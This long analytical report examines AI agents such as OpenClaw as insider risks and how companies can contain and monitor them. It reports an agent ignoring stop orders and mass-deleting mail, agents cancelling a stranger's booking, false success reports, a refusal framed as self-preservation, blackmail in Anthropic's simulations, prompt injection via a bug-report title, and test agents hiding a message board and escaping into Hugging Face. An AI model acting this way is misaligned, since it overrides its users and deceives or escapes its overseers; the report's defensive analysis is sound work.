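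Attackers have used several of the same methods outside the laboratory, and the clearest case is the attack through Cline, an AI coding assistant. According to the security firm grith.ai, as reported by Krebs on Security, Cline's developers had set up an AI agent to sort incoming bug reports on GitHub. Anyone could trigger the agent by filing a report, and it didn't check the title for hostile content. On January 28, an attacker filed a report whose title looked like a note about performance but contained an instruction to install a package. The attacker then exploited several other weaknesses to get a malicious package into Cline's regular release, which developers received as an official update. The update installed OpenClaw, with full system access, on thousands of machines without their owners' consent.

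In this case, the attacker turned Cline's bug-sorting agent against its owner and delivered OpenClaw as the payload. The case shows that hidden instructions can work against a real company's agent, and that a company can end up with OpenClaw on its computers without any employee choosing it. Krebs reported the installations but did not describe any data theft that followed, so the loss from the breach is unknown.

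The same is true of the password-stealing skills and the altered MemTensor plugin. Criminals clearly built and distributed them, and some users probably lost credentials, but the reports give the number of skills and downloads, not the damage at particular organizations. SecurityScorecard linked 549 exposed installations to earlier breach activity, but attackers could have used OpenClaw to get in, or the same server could have been involved in an unrelated breach.

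The closest case to an organizational loss is a listing on a criminal forum, which Claw Times described in a summary of a VentureBeat report. The seller offered access to a chief executive's computer, where OpenClaw kept its working files as unencrypted text, and noted that the executive was using the agent at the time. "The CEO's assistant can be your assistant", a security researcher told VentureBeat. The listing shows that an agent can make access to a computer more valuable by gathering information about its owner's affairs in one folder, though it doesn't establish that the seller got in through OpenClaw.

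Few cases are public, which could mean such losses are rare. But companies often keep breaches quiet, and they can mistake this kind of breach for the work of an employee or a password thief if nobody reads the agent's transcript.

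## Whether agents do harm without an attacker

The transcript may also show that nobody attacked the agent. The best-known OpenClaw accident involved no attacker, and it happened to someone whose job is to stop AI systems from doing things people don't want.

### The deleted inbox

Summer Yue is director of alignment at Meta's superintelligence lab. For weeks she had OpenClaw go through a small test inbox, suggest what to archive or delete, and wait for her approval. This worked well. In February 2026 she gave it her real inbox with the same instruction, which ended "don't action until I tell you to" (quoted in Willison, 2026).

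The agent started deleting mail anyway. In her screenshot, Yue asks at 6:00 p.m. what it is doing and tells it to stop at 6:01, 6:02 and 6:03, the last time in capitals. The agent kept issuing commands, including one labeled "Nuclear option" to delete everything older than February 15 that wasn't on its list of mail to keep. She couldn't stop it from her phone, so she ran to the Mac mini hosting it and shut down its processes. By then it had deleted hundreds of emails, according to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*.

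Yue blamed compaction. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once, so OpenClaw compresses the conversation when a long session reaches that limit. Her real inbox, unlike her test inbox, was large enough to trigger this, and she said her instruction got lost in the compression.

This explanation is plausible, but it is her own reconstruction. She had also deleted every line she could find in the agent's instruction files that told it to be proactive, but she said in a reply on X, quoted by Windows Central, that she might have missed one. Compaction also doesn't obviously explain why the agent ignored her later messages, though that is partly a question of how people can stop an agent mid-task.

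OpenClaw has a safeguard meant for this situation. *Agents of Chaos* (Shapira, Wendler et al., 2026) describes how the software prompts an agent to save important information before compressing the conversation, but the model still has to pick out what is important. A rule in the agent's standing instructions would have been safer than one typed into the chat, because OpenClaw sends those instructions to the model on every turn. After the deletion, the agent apologized and wrote the rule into its memory. That was an improvement, but Varonis's test agent broke a rule about verifying senders that was in its instructions the whole time.

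Yue called it a "rookie mistake" and said that weeks of success on the test inbox had made her overconfident. Many companies would run a trial in much the same way. The finance analyst might test her agent on twenty invoices and tell it never to write to a supplier without asking her. At the end of the quarter it gets four hundred invoices, and it might lose the rule around the three-hundredth. A trainee who had followed the rule for three weeks would probably still remember it when the workload grew.

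### The gym's waiting list

Unlike Yue's agent, which lost an instruction, the agent in the gym case had no such instruction to lose. ABC News reported the case in August 2026. An Australian man named Andrew asked OpenClaw to book his gym classes. According to the passage Schneier quotes, the agent reported minutes later that it could book him in several weeks ahead, far beyond the gym's limit. Andrew was fourth on the waiting list for a class that week and asked whether the agent could move him to the top. The agent found that the booking system didn't check who was canceling a reservation. It tested this by canceling the reservation of the person in first place, which moved Andrew up to third.

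He asked the agent to undo it, but the agent replied, "Bad news – I can't add them back", according to Information Age's *AI agent hacks gym to book workout*.

Andrew had asked whether it was possible to be moved up, which didn't mean he wanted a stranger thrown out of the line. One of Schneier's readers took the question as a request and wondered why he was alarmed. The Australian Signals Directorate (ASD), the government's cybersecurity agency, treated the case as specification gaming, which means reaching a goal through a loophole that conflicts with what the user intended. ASD (2026) advises people to give agents only low-risk tasks and to approve their actions, particularly where other people or outside services may be affected.

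This story warrants caution because Andrew works for a company that sells AI products, and some of Schneier's readers suspected exaggeration. The accounts also differ on how far ahead the agent could book. Axios' *Tenacious AI agents expose dark side of machine autonomy* (2026) reports months rather than weeks.

An experiment by the security firm Aikido makes the original case more credible. Aikido built an imitation booking site with the same two weaknesses. Only the web page enforced the seven-day booking limit, and the cancellation function didn't check whose booking it was. Aikido then ran OpenClaw with Claude Opus 4.6, which a later post by Willison (2026) identifies as the model in the original case. The agent got around the booking limit in nine of ten runs, according to ClawBeat's *Claude Opus 4.6 Bypasses Gym Booking Limit* (2026). In two runs, it went on to cancel another member's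 confirmed booking. In one of those two, the agent wrote in its transcript that this was wrong and expressed regret.

Because Aikido had built the flaws in, nine out of ten measures how often this agent used an open shortcut, but not how often an agent at work will come across one. Aikido had also switched off the model's extended thinking, which might have affected the results.

The gym case also differs from the usual insider case because the victim was an outsider. The agent served its owner, if clumsily, at a stranger's expense. If the analyst's agent got her company an earlier delivery by canceling another customer's slot on a supplier's website, the company's files and accounts would be untouched. But the supplier would be furious, the company might face a lawsuit, and the request would have come from the company's account.

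### Six agents and twenty researchers

Yue and Andrew each reported a single episode. Shapira and colleagues watched six OpenClaw agents for two weeks, around February 2026. Each agent ran on its own virtual machine and had an email account and access to a shared Discord server. It could run any command, in some cases with administrator rights, and rewrite its own instructions. Four of the agents used Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and two used Claude Opus 4.6. Twenty AI researchers then tried to make them misbehave.

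The study reports eleven cases in detail, along with five in which the agents resisted. It doesn't estimate failure rates, because its purpose was to find out what can go wrong, and one example is enough to show that a failure is possible. Almost everyone who talked to the agents was testing them, so nearly all the harm traced back to a tester. But a well-meaning colleague might make several of the same requests.

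In one case, a researcher asked an agent called Ash, which she didn't own, to keep a made-up password secret and then to delete the email that mentioned it. Ash had no tool for deleting email. When she kept asking, it suggested resetting its whole email account, checked twice that she wanted this, and wiped its own mail setup, which its owner had to reinstall. Ash reported that the secret was gone, but the email was still on the provider's server. Someone embarrassed about sending a password to the wrong address could easily have made the same request.

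Other harms needed even less pressure:

- Asked to keep an eye on a file, Ash started two background programs that would run forever, and announced that the setup was complete.
- Two agents told to respond to each other's messages were still doing so at least nine days later. They had used about 60,000 tokens by then, which is a small bill, but nobody had set an end point and neither agent supplied one.
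- Ash published an account of its first week that named six researchers who hadn't agreed to it.

A third agent, Jarvis, refused to give a researcher the Social Security number in one of its owner's emails. When the researcher asked for the emails themselves, Jarvis sent the full text, including the number, a bank account and medical details. The test was hostile, since the researcher had invented a project and a deadline to get the emails, but a colleague with a real deadline would presumably have received the same text.

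The most serious damage did require an attacker. One researcher switched to the Discord name of Ash's owner and opened a new private channel, where Ash accepted the name and deleted its own memory and instruction files on request. Another persuaded Ash to adopt a "constitution" on a page the researcher could still edit, then added invented holidays with special rules. On one of these holidays, Ash tried to get other agents to shut down. A third researcher, also posing as the owner, had Ash send everyone on its mailing list a false warning about a named man. These were takeovers by an outsider, like those that Varonis and Microsoft Research staged.

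The agents did better against attacks that were easy to recognize. They refused to follow commands hidden in encoded text or in a picture, forge a sender's address, or alter stored emails. Pinchy, the Varonis agent, had shown much the same pattern when it spotted the malicious app but sent passwords to a polite stranger.

Shapira and colleagues think the agents lacked a reliable picture of whom they served and who else their actions might affect, so they tended to satisfy whoever was most insistent or had spoken last. They also found that the agents could not tell when a task was beyond their abilities. Some of the failures have simple remedies, though others probably don't. For example, a tool for deleting single emails might have saved Ash's mail setup.

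An agent acting as a malicious insider would need more initiative than these agents showed. OpenClaw's scheduler lets an agent work toward a goal without prompting, and the researchers were surprised at how rarely the agents used it. Even when told to act independently, the agents usually asked for detailed instructions. Software bugs explain part of this, but the researchers saw no change after fixing them.

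Ash once refused to delete its whole memory file, writing that it would not "cease existing as a coherent agent". The demand came from a researcher who was angry about the published names and pressed Ash for one concession after another. Ash agreed to most of them, even to leaving the server. The refusal is weak evidence that Ash put its own survival above its owner's wishes, because Ash deleted the same file, and others, for the person it took to be its owner.

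### When the goal conflicts with the employer

In *Agentic Misalignment* (Lynch, Wright et al., 2025), Anthropic tested whether AI agents do harm without an attacker. It put 16 models from several developers into simulated companies, gave them harmless business goals, and let them read and send company email. In the best-known scenario, the model learned from the emails that an executive was having an affair and was about to shut the model down and replace it. Claude Opus 4 and Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash blackmailed him in 96% of runs, OpenAI's GPT-4.1 and xAI's Grok 3 Beta in 80%, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79%. In another scenario, some models leaked confidential documents to a competitor whose aims fitted their assigned goal better than their employer's did.

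No outsider had tampered with these models, yet they behaved as a security team would expect a malicious insider to behave. The usual criticism is that the scenarios were contrived. The model had little to read apart from the threat and the material for blackmail, and the researchers had ruled out most of the gentler options. They acknowledged this and said they knew of no such case in real use. A model might also have been continuing what looked like a thriller rather than acting as it would in an office. But Claude Opus 4 blackmailed the executive in 55% of the runs in which it stated that the situation was real and in only 6.5% of those in which it stated that it was being tested, which counts against that explanation.

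Those models are more than a year old, so their rates are a poor guide to the agents companies use today. The tests of Claude Opus 4.6 by Aikido and by Shapira and colleagues used more ordinary situations. Neither included a threat to replace the agent, so they can't show whether newer models would still resort to blackmail. In Aikido's test, however, a 2026 model did act against a stranger over a minor matter, a gym class.

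The most serious case of 2026 occurred in July, when agents that OpenAI was running in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face. The evaluation was not designed to test loyalty, and the agents had no connection to OpenClaw. SBS News' *'Literally terrifying'* reports that Hugging Face spotted the intrusion and traced it to an autonomous agent system.

According to Axios, the agents had first spent weeks exploiting OpenAI's own test systems. They found a way to leave messages for later agents and used it to exchange passwords, methods and plans. OpenAI's staff, who did not know this message board existed, wiped it while dealing with a server failure, but the agents had another within two days.

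OpenAI's researchers discovered both boards only when they later analyzed the agents' behavior. By then, the agents had used the boards to get out of their test environment and into Hugging Face. This may have been the kind of reward hacking that Hayete Gallot of Microsoft later described. The AI researcher Toby Walsh complained to SBS News that the public depends on OpenAI's goodwill to find out what is happening.

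OpenAI was testing hacking skills, so looking for weaknesses was part of the job, which it isn't for an office agent that matches invoices. But the test didn't include breaking into another company or sharing passwords. Axios sees the same persistence in the gym case and notes that it also makes agents valuable. In August, Anthropic reported that Claude had made a major advance on a 167-year-old mathematical problem after 650 failed ideas. A company that pays for a persistent agent can't be sure it will stop when the obstacle is a rule.

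This kind of harm could also arise in routine office work. Suppose the analyst's manager wants 98% of invoices to match their purchase orders by the end of the month, and the analyst passes the target on to her agent. If the agent can edit purchase orders, it could reach 98% by changing them to fit the invoices. Her permissions would allow each edit and the target would be met, but the company would pay any overcharges on those invoices.

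A reader's comment on Krebs on Security describes a case much closer to ordinary insider crime. According to the reader, an Alibaba technical paper reported that one of the company's models, while still in training, had connected to the outside internet and tried to mine cryptocurrency. The company's cloud security team noticed the connections. An employee who did this on company servers would probably be fired for deliberate misconduct.

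### How far the word "malicious" applies

Some of the cases fit the three types of insider more easily than others:

| Case | Setting | Hostile person needed? | Closest type of insider |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Yue's deleted inbox | Personal use, as far as her posts show | No | Negligent, by accident |
| The gym's waiting list | Personal use | No | Negligent toward its owner, and a deliberate rule-breaker toward the gym |
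| Aikido's imitation gym | Laboratory | No | The same |
| Ash's mail setup, endless programs and published names | Laboratory | No | Negligent |
| Jarvis and the private emails | Laboratory | Probably not | Negligent, though a tester exploited it |
| Ash's false owner and its "constitution" | Laboratory | Yes | Compromised |
| Blackmail and leaks in *Agentic Misalignment* | Laboratory, in simulated companies | No | Malicious in behavior |
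| Alibaba's model in training | A company's development systems | No | Malicious in behavior |
| OpenAI's test agents | Laboratory, but with real damage outside it | No | Malicious in behavior |

None of these cases comes from an ordinary workplace. Cline's bug-sorting agent was working for a real company, but an outsider had hijacked it. The nearest example is a coding agent made by Replit. In 2025, according to Windows Central, it destroyed part of a company's software project during a 12-day experiment and then gave false accounts of what it had done. That would make a person look guilty, but it is harder to judge in an agent, because Ash also reported success when it had failed and showed no sign of having anything to hide.

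It is well established that agents make damaging mistakes on their own, but hardly anyone has published evidence of how often this happens in companies. The reported cases are also skewed toward people who, like Yue and Andrew, chose to tell their stories in public.

CISA distinguishes accidents from negligence. Yue's case looks like an accident because the instruction was apparently no longer in the model's context. The gym agent's case is closer to negligence, especially since the transcript of one of Aikido's runs includes an acknowledgment that the action was wrong.

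Whether any agent has been malicious depends on what the word means. None of the cases shows an agent that wanted to hurt its owner's organization as an end in itself, but few human insiders want that either. An analyst who sells the quarterly forecast usually wants the money and accepts the damage to her employer. If that counts as malice, the blackmail in Anthropic's simulations was malicious, and the break-in at Hugging Face arguably was too, since the agents did harm in pursuit of a goal they had been given. This judgment is about their behavior and doesn't require a theory of machine consciousness. It remains unclear whether anything in a model should be called a motive.

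There is much less evidence for OpenClaw. The only case from real use that comes close to deliberate misconduct is the gym booking, in which the agent was working for its owner against someone else. A company deciding today whether to let the analyst keep her agent has more reason to worry that it will lose instructions or take shortcuts it shouldn't to finish a task than that it will deliberately act against the company.

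Preparing only for accidents would still be a mistake. Clearer instructions and a larger test inbox might have saved Yue's email, but they would probably have done little about agents that had a new message board running two days after the old one disappeared.

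## Whether narrower permissions contain an agent and leave it useful

Restricting an agent's access works the same way whatever makes the agent misbehave. If the analyst's agent can't open the payroll folder, it can't leak the payroll file, whether it is obeying a hidden instruction, has lost a rule during compaction or is pursuing a target too aggressively. This helps a company that can't predict the cause. But the restriction also blocks legitimate uses of the same access.

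IMDA's *Responsible Deployment of OpenClaw* (2026), Singapore's guidance of May 14, draws on the experience of government agencies and of companies such as Grab, Microsoft and Tencent. It describes "an inherent trade-off between safety and helpfulness". A personal assistant needs autonomy and broad access to data to be helpful, but both make leaks and unpredictable actions more likely. IMDA doesn't name a correct balance, but it wants people to accept the risk deliberately, not because they overlooked the default settings. The analyst kept the defaults without making that decision.

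### Rebuilding the analyst's agent

Suppose her company's IT department lets her keep the agent but rebuilds it for its one job, matching invoices to purchase orders. The department first moves OpenClaw from her work laptop to a separate machine, as IMDA advises.

The company then creates an agent identity, an account that belongs to the agent alone. This account can read a list of open purchase orders and one mail folder, into which a mail rule copies supplier invoices. It can also write to a results spreadsheet that the analyst checks. The agent cannot open the payroll folder, the forecasts or the analyst's years of correspondence with the bank, and the mail server's log now shows its name instead of hers. But if an administrator copies the analyst's rights to the new account, the agent will have the same access she does, and the main gain will be a clearer log.

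Splitting the company's work among several narrow agents, as IMDA advises, doesn't by itself isolate them from one another. According to OpenClaw's trust model, any agent that has tools and runs outside a sandbox can, by default, read and search the sessions of every other agent on the same gateway, and send them messages. If the company ran the invoice agent alongside one for the personnel department, a hidden instruction in an invoice could make the invoice agent search the personnel agent's transcripts. An administrator can change this setting or run a separate gateway for each agent.

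The agent needs tokens to use its account. These should be narrow, so that the agent can read mail but not send or delete it, and they should expire soon. A thief who copies a one-hour token has at most an hour to use it, whereas the token on the analyst's laptop might have worked for months. Expiry doesn't stop an attack that finishes sooner, though, and an agent may need only minutes. The choice of tokens also depends on what each service offers. In May, IMDA noted that standard ways of giving agents fine-grained access by role were still under development.

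The agent doesn't have to hold a working token at all. IMDA recommends credential injection, which might work like this when the agent fetches an invoice:

1. The agent sends the mail server a request with a placeholder where the token belongs.
2. The request goes to a proxy, a separate program that all the agent's outgoing traffic has to pass through.
3. The proxy checks that the agent may contact this server, takes the real token from a store that the agent can't open, and swaps it for the placeholder.
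4. The mail server answers, and the proxy passes the invoice back to the agent.
5. The system revokes the token.

A malicious skill that searched the agent's files would find only the placeholder, which is useless to an attacker working from another computer. But the proxy has no information about why the agent makes a request, so an outsider who has taken over the agent can still use it to make any request that the real token permits.

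On the separate machine, a sandbox keeps the agent away from the settings and logs meant to restrain it. IMDA considers this essential, and doesn't regard an agent as contained if it can turn off its own logging, network rules or emergency stop. Sandboxes differ a lot in strength. A container shares the core of the host's operating system, and IMDA warns that a program can escape from one. A virtual machine has its own operating system, which makes escape harder, but IMDA still wants other safeguards around it.

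Some sandboxes restrict only part of an agent. Anthropic's *Configure the sandboxed Bash tool* explains that the sandbox in Claude Code, the company's coding agent, restricts shell commands but not the agent's own file tools. IMDA therefore recommends testing the restrictions by attempting forbidden actions, such as asking the agent to open a file it shouldn't be able to reach. A network rule can also look correct but have no effect because of another setting on the machine.

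Security vendors also suggest limiting the agent's tools. Palo Alto Networks' *How Autonomous AI Agents Like Openclaw are Reshaping Enterprise Identity Security* recommends explicit lists of the commands and folders an agent may use. Akamai's *From Clawdbot to OpenClaw* proposes replacing the general command line with a few approved commands. In Akamai's example, a skill that organizes files gets access to certain folders but not to the network, which it doesn't need.

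The invoice agent needs network access only to reach the mail server, the purchase orders, the results spreadsheet and the company that runs its model. The proxy refuses all other connections, so an instruction to upload invoices to an unknown website fails. IMDA prefers a proxy to a simple firewall list because a proxy can also limit how often the agent sends requests and inspect their contents. NVIDIA's NemoClaw leaves a gap because an agent could still send data out through the approved mail server. The token prevents this by allowing the agent to read mail but not send it.

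The controls affect the lethal trifecta (private data, untrusted content and a way to send data out) and the analyst's work roughly as follows:

| Control | What it removes from the trifecta | What the analyst loses |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identity with few rights | Most private data, including payroll and old mail | Answers to questions such as whether a supplier promised a discount last year |
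| Narrow, short-lived tokens | Sending by email | Automatic queries to suppliers when an invoice doesn't match |
| Credentials held by a proxy | Nothing directly, but a thief can't copy the keys | Any service that doesn't work with the proxy |
| Separate machine and sandbox | Private files on her laptop | Help with the spreadsheets she keeps there |
| Limits on outgoing connections | Sending to unknown addresses, and hostile web pages | Looking up a new supplier online |
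| Human approval of messages | Sending without anyone noticing | Replies that go out before she starts work |

None of these controls removes untrusted content completely, because the agent's job is to read documents from outside the company. The company could let the agent read only invoices from known suppliers' addresses, in line with IMDA's advice to use trusted sources, and have a person process the rest. But if a criminal broke into a known supplier's mailbox, invoices sent from it would still reach the agent.

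The rebuilt agent can still find the invoices that don't match, as the analyst originally asked. It can't write to suppliers, sort her inbox or move her meetings. She has lost little if she mainly wanted the matching, but if she liked having one assistant for everything, she has lost most of that and might be tempted to install another copy of OpenClaw at home. IMDA gives no figures for how much useful work its controls prevent.

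Even this agent goes further than IMDA advises. The case study recommends against giving OpenClaw financial information, and against using the open-source version in systems that handle sensitive data. One reason is that the software is immature. By late April, the vulnerability tracker OpenCVE had listed more than 400 flaws in OpenClaw, with over 100 rated high and over 10 critical. For the most important systems, IMDA wants products with identity management and policy enforcement built in. A leaked supplier invoice would usually do less damage than a leaked payroll file, so a company might reasonably accept the risk. But it should know it is departing from the guidance.

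### Approvals the agent can't skip

The analyst may want the agent to write supplier queries again, even if only as drafts that the mail system holds until she approves them. IMDA recommends human approval for high-stakes or irreversible actions, including financial transactions, running code on live systems, deleting critical data and sending messages on the organization's behalf. It recommends that software outside the model enforce the approval where possible, because an agent may bypass or "forget" a rule in its prompt, as Summer Yue's agent apparently did.

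Having a person approve every action would take too long. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose an agent takes 200 actions a day and saves its user an hour, and each action takes 20 seconds to check. Checking all of them would take about 67 minutes, which is more time than the agent saves. If only 5% of the actions needed approval, the user would check ten and spend a little over three minutes.

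With fewer requests to approve, the analyst can also review each one more carefully. In 20 seconds she can check a message's recipient, but she can't read a long attachment. If she had 200 requests a day, she would probably start approving them without reading them. With ten, she could spend two minutes on each and finish in 20 minutes.

The company then needs to choose the 5% carefully. It can define it in advance by type of action, such as any message to an outsider, any deletion or any change to a supplier's record. It shouldn't leave the choice to the agent's own model, because text that gets the model to send a file may also get it to classify the file as harmless. The other 95% should be actions that the company can easily undo or that can't do much damage. Saving a note to memory may not qualify, even though it appears to, because a false note about a supplier's bank details could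 cost the company money a month later.

OpenClaw's own approval feature is off by default for a single operator. The developers describe approvals as guardrails for what the operator intends, and recommend sandboxing and separate machines for strong protection. An approval applies to one exact request, and OpenClaw tries to track the local files the command uses directly. But it doesn't follow every way a program can load more code, so someone who approves a harmless-looking script may also be approving code they haven't seen.

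IMDA therefore suggests testing the approvals before relying on them. A tester might ask the agent to "clean up the folder" and check that it shows what it plans to delete and waits for an answer. IMDA also recommends testing during a long, multi-step task and checking what the agent does when the person says no. As far as Yue's account shows, her weeks with a small inbox included neither a long session nor a refusal.

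### What OpenClaw 2.0 leaves to its users

OpenClaw's developers could have made some of this work unnecessary by giving version 2.0 stricter defaults. They did tighten one important setting. According to Help Net Security's *The OpenClaw 2.0 release moves your sessions into SQLite*, the setup program now stops any installation that would expose OpenClaw to a network without authentication. This should reduce the number of open control pages like those Jamieson O'Reilly found in January.

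But The Register's reviewer found that the sandbox is still off by default and stored secrets are still unencrypted, so someone who accepts the defaults will have roughly the agent that the analyst had at the start. Help Net Security noted that OpenClaw also keeps an unencrypted partial copy of the transcript in the browser profile to start faster. The new setup program looks for AI logins that the user already has, such as a ChatGPT or Claude sign-in or an API key, then tests the chosen one and saves it. Reusing a login is convenient, but it goes against IMDA's advice to create separate credentials for the agent.

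In version 2.0's shared cloud sessions, the owner decides whether each person can read, suggest changes, work on a draft or take part directly. According to Help Net Security, the developers say these controls are not a security boundary.

OpenClaw's trust model assumes that everyone who uses a gateway trusts each other. OpenClaw offers named roles that limit what each teammate can do, but its documentation describes them only as guardrails. According to the United Nations University, OpenClaw puts all conversations into a single context by default, so when people share an agent built for one person, one user's history, files and API keys can become visible to another. A finance department that wants to keep a temp away from payroll data should therefore run a separate gateway rather than rely on a role.

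The size of the update is another reason to enforce limits outside OpenClaw. In *OpenClaw 2.0, Accidentally* (Rudolph, 2026), the project's community manager reports that 933 people contributed to the update and that it contains about half of all the code submissions the project had ever merged. A company that had carefully reviewed the previous version would have to review a largely new program, while a proxy or a mail rule would keep working as before.

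NanoClaw, a smaller open-source alternative to OpenClaw, is built around isolation. The software engineer Gavriel Cohen released it on January 31, 2026, in response to what VentureBeat's *NanoClaw solves one of OpenClaw's biggest security issues* calls the "security nightmare" of complex agent software without a sandbox. In March, Docker (2026) announced that users could run NanoClaw with a single command inside Docker's sandboxes, which are based on very small virtual machines. OpenClaw users have to set up the isolation themselves, and many won't.

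The praise for NanoClaw comes from people with some interest in it. Docker was announcing a partnership, and VentureBeat disclosed that Cohen is also an executive at a public relations firm that often works with companies VentureBeat covers. Stronger isolation would protect the analyst's laptop with either program, but not her mailbox if she connected it with a token that lets the agent read and send any email.

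OpenClaw Enterprise, which the project announced in September, is supposed to remove the assumption that everyone on a gateway trusts each other. Lin writes that it supports separate groups of users and that a language model reviews what agents do, in addition to the sandbox and permissions. A company can also replace the sandbox or the model with its own. Red Hat and NVIDIA are helping to develop it. It may be the fix companies need once it is past the pilot stage.

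### Access for one task at a time

Even an account with narrow permissions keeps them all day, although the invoice agent works for perhaps half an hour. On October 19, Microsoft announced Dynamic Permissions, a feature that gives an agent the access a single task needs and withdraws it when the task ends. According to Riley, companywide limits also prevent the agent from having more authority than the person it works for.

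That upper limit would not have helped the analyst much, because the original problem was an agent with exactly her authority. Limiting access to one task would help more. Her agent could read invoices at seven but would have no access by eight, so an attacker could do little after that with a hostile note in its memory.

However, somebody has to translate "check the new invoices" into a list of permissions. An administrator can do this once for a job that repeats every weekday, but unplanned requests are much harder to translate. If the system grants permissions too generously, the agent has broad access again for as long as the task lasts, and if it grants too few, the agent gets stuck and asks for more.

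Dynamic Permissions was still in preview when Bradley (2026) described it on November 17 in *How Microsoft Entra Dynamic Permissions preview works*. The preview includes rules for separation of duties, an old accounting safeguard that prevents anyone from holding two powers that are dangerous together. For example, neither a clerk nor an agent should be able to both change a supplier's bank details and release a payment to that supplier.

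A second feature, Dynamic Conditional Access, reduces an agent's rights as its assessed risk rises. Kovacs (2026) also reports this in *Microsoft Targets Rogue AI Agents With Dynamic Permissions, Risk Scoring*, and Riley describes the steps. The agent might first lose write access but keep read access. The system can then hold higher-impact actions until a person approves them, and at the highest risk it isolates or stops the agent. How well this works depends on the risk scores, which in turn depend on monitoring.

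Reducing access in steps makes false alarms less disruptive. If the system wrongly suspects the analyst's agent, she may have to approve a few actions but can still get her results. But the first step, read-only access, prevents sabotage better than theft. A read-only agent can still leak data, so the system must also stop it from sending messages to prevent theft.

### Why AI companies give their own agents more access

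Some of the companies that know these models best have been giving their agents more access. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products* (2026) reports that a year earlier the company would have refused to give Claude enough access to take down an internal service. By May 2026 such access was routine, and Anthropic says its developers are more productive as a result.

Anthropic divides the risk into how likely a failure is and how much damage it could do, and says that safeguards and better training have steadily reduced the likelihood. This can justify wider access only if the likelihood falls faster than the possible damage grows. In a hypothetical case where failures become ten times rarer but can do twenty times as much damage, the expected loss doubles.

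In Lin's post, the OpenAI engineer RJ Marsan says that an internal agent called Androidclaw has access to the team's context, code and logs. If someone mentions that streaming seems glitchy, Androidclaw can trace the problem, write a fix and merge it. An administrator could hardly have listed in advance which files and logs that would take. This is one enthusiastic user's account on the project's own blog, but it is a good example of work that an agent with narrow permissions couldn't do.

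OpenAI gives the agent broad access, but within limits that other software enforces. In a post on its developer site, the company lists sandboxing, automatic review, agent identities and control services outside the agent among the protections for agents of this kind.

Broad access is also easier to justify for code than for a finance department's files. Programmers keep old versions of their code and can usually reverse a bad change, though not every consequence of it. The analyst can't take back a payroll file once a stranger has it. Her company probably also has nobody whose job is to build and test a containment system for agents. A company could therefore reasonably give its programmers' agents broad access and limit the invoice agent to a short list of permissions.

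### Harm within the permissions

The rebuilt invoice agent can still do harm without exceeding its permissions. Suppose a supplier charges 8% more than agreed and hides an instruction in the invoice telling the agent to report a match. The agent opens the invoice, compares it with the purchase order and writes "match" in the results spreadsheet. Its job includes all three actions. It uses only connections the proxy allows and sends no message that would need approval.

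WWT, an IT services company, makes a similar point about data theft in *AI agent security needs a control plane, not just a sandbox*. Containing an agent doesn't show whether it is using a permitted tool to take data out. The article is about DefenseClaw, a Cisco product that inspects what agents do, but the limitation is real, because a permission covers a type of action, such as writing to a spreadsheet, and writing a false result is the same type of action as writing an honest one.

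The company can sometimes deal with this by taking the decision away from the model. If the accounting system blocks payments above the purchase order amount, the false match won't lead to an overpayment. The agent is useful mainly for reading invoices in many different formats, and ordinary software can compare two totals more reliably. This doesn't work as well for a consultant's bill without an agreed price, where somebody has to judge whether forty hours was reasonable.

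Some tasks need all three parts of the trifecta. Suppose a payroll clerk has an agent that reads employees' emailed changes of bank details, updates the payroll file and sends it to an outside payroll company each month. The employer can give the agent its own account, limit its access to two days a month and allow it to send the file to only one address. If a criminal writes from an employee's hijacked email account and asks for the salary to go to a new bank account, the agent can still put that account number in the file and send it to the payroll company without exceeding its permissions.

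A human clerk could fall for the same email. Payroll departments can protect themselves by having a second person compare each month's file with the previous one and phone anyone whose account number has changed.

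## Whether monitoring can detect and stop a harmful agent

Comparing each month's payroll file with the previous one is a simple kind of monitoring that works because the file is short, suspicious changes are easy to spot, and someone has time to call and check before the money goes out. An agent that takes hundreds of actions a day in several systems is much harder to monitor. The company has to find the agent, distinguish its actions from its user's, record them, judge which are harmful, and intervene in time. A failure at an early step usually undermines the later ones.

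### Finding the agents

Microsoft says customers first ask, "Do I even know which agents I have?" Microsoft (2026) announced in November that organizations had registered more than 50 million agents in Agent 365 since May. But if the finance analyst never told anyone about her OpenClaw agent, it won't be in the register, and the company has to search for it.

The hunting queries that Microsoft's researchers published in February are ready-made searches for this purpose. They run in Microsoft Defender, the company's security software, on records that computers and cloud services already send to it. They look for:

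- Programs with "openclaw", "moltbot" or "clawdbot" in their name or in the command that started them. One version covers staff computers and another covers cloud servers.
- Commands that install a skill from ClawHub. The results list the skills found on the fewest computers first, because a rare name may be an imitation of an approved skill.
- New or changed extensions in a popular code editor, especially in sudden bursts.
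- Outside apps with far-reaching rights to company accounts, along with who published them and whether an administrator approved them.
- Agents that have started accepting network connections, which could mean an exposed control page.
- Agents that start a command line or a download tool.

A match warrants further investigation but doesn't prove harm. OpenClaw routinely runs commands, so the last search will find plenty of harmless activity. The researchers advise prioritizing cases where the new program touches stored credentials, installs software or contacts unusual addresses. For the first search, they suggest checking whether the computer belongs to an approved trial.

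Searching by name is quick but easy to evade. It could miss a renamed copy of OpenClaw or a similar agent such as NanoClaw. Most of the searches also cover only machines that report to Defender. The search for outside apps has the best chance of finding an agent on a home laptop, because the company's mail service may have recorded the access it gave the agent.

By October, Microsoft had moved from searching for a few names to detecting 60 types of local agent, which run on an employee's machine. According to Riley, 35 of these were new, and the list includes Claude Code, OpenAI's Codex and GitHub Copilot. ThreatRoundup's *Microsoft Wants to Police the AI Agents on Your Windows PCs* (2026) reported that the list was due to grow to 65. Microsoft's *Now generally available* (2026) announced the general release of the detection feature on October 29. Digital Matters' *Microsoft's Agent Risk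 Controls Treat AI Agents as Insiders* (2026) reported that it worked on Windows and was in preview on Macs.

A company can also act on the discovery of an agent without judging what the agent does. *Microsoft Ignite 2026* (Burgerhout, 2026) describes a preview feature that marks a computer as noncompliant if it has an unapproved agent. The company's login system then blocks that computer from company data. Companies already do this to computers with outdated operating systems or unencrypted disks. The feature suits a company that wants to ban OpenClaw, but a company that wants to let the analyst keep her agent still has to monitor what it does.

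### Telling the agent from its user

The analyst and her original agent share one account, so the mail server's record of the payroll email doesn't show which of them sent it. Her laptop's records may help, because they can show that OpenClaw, not her mail program, connected to the server. But the agent reaches the accounting system through her own logged-in browser, so the laptop may record the same program whether she or the agent acted.

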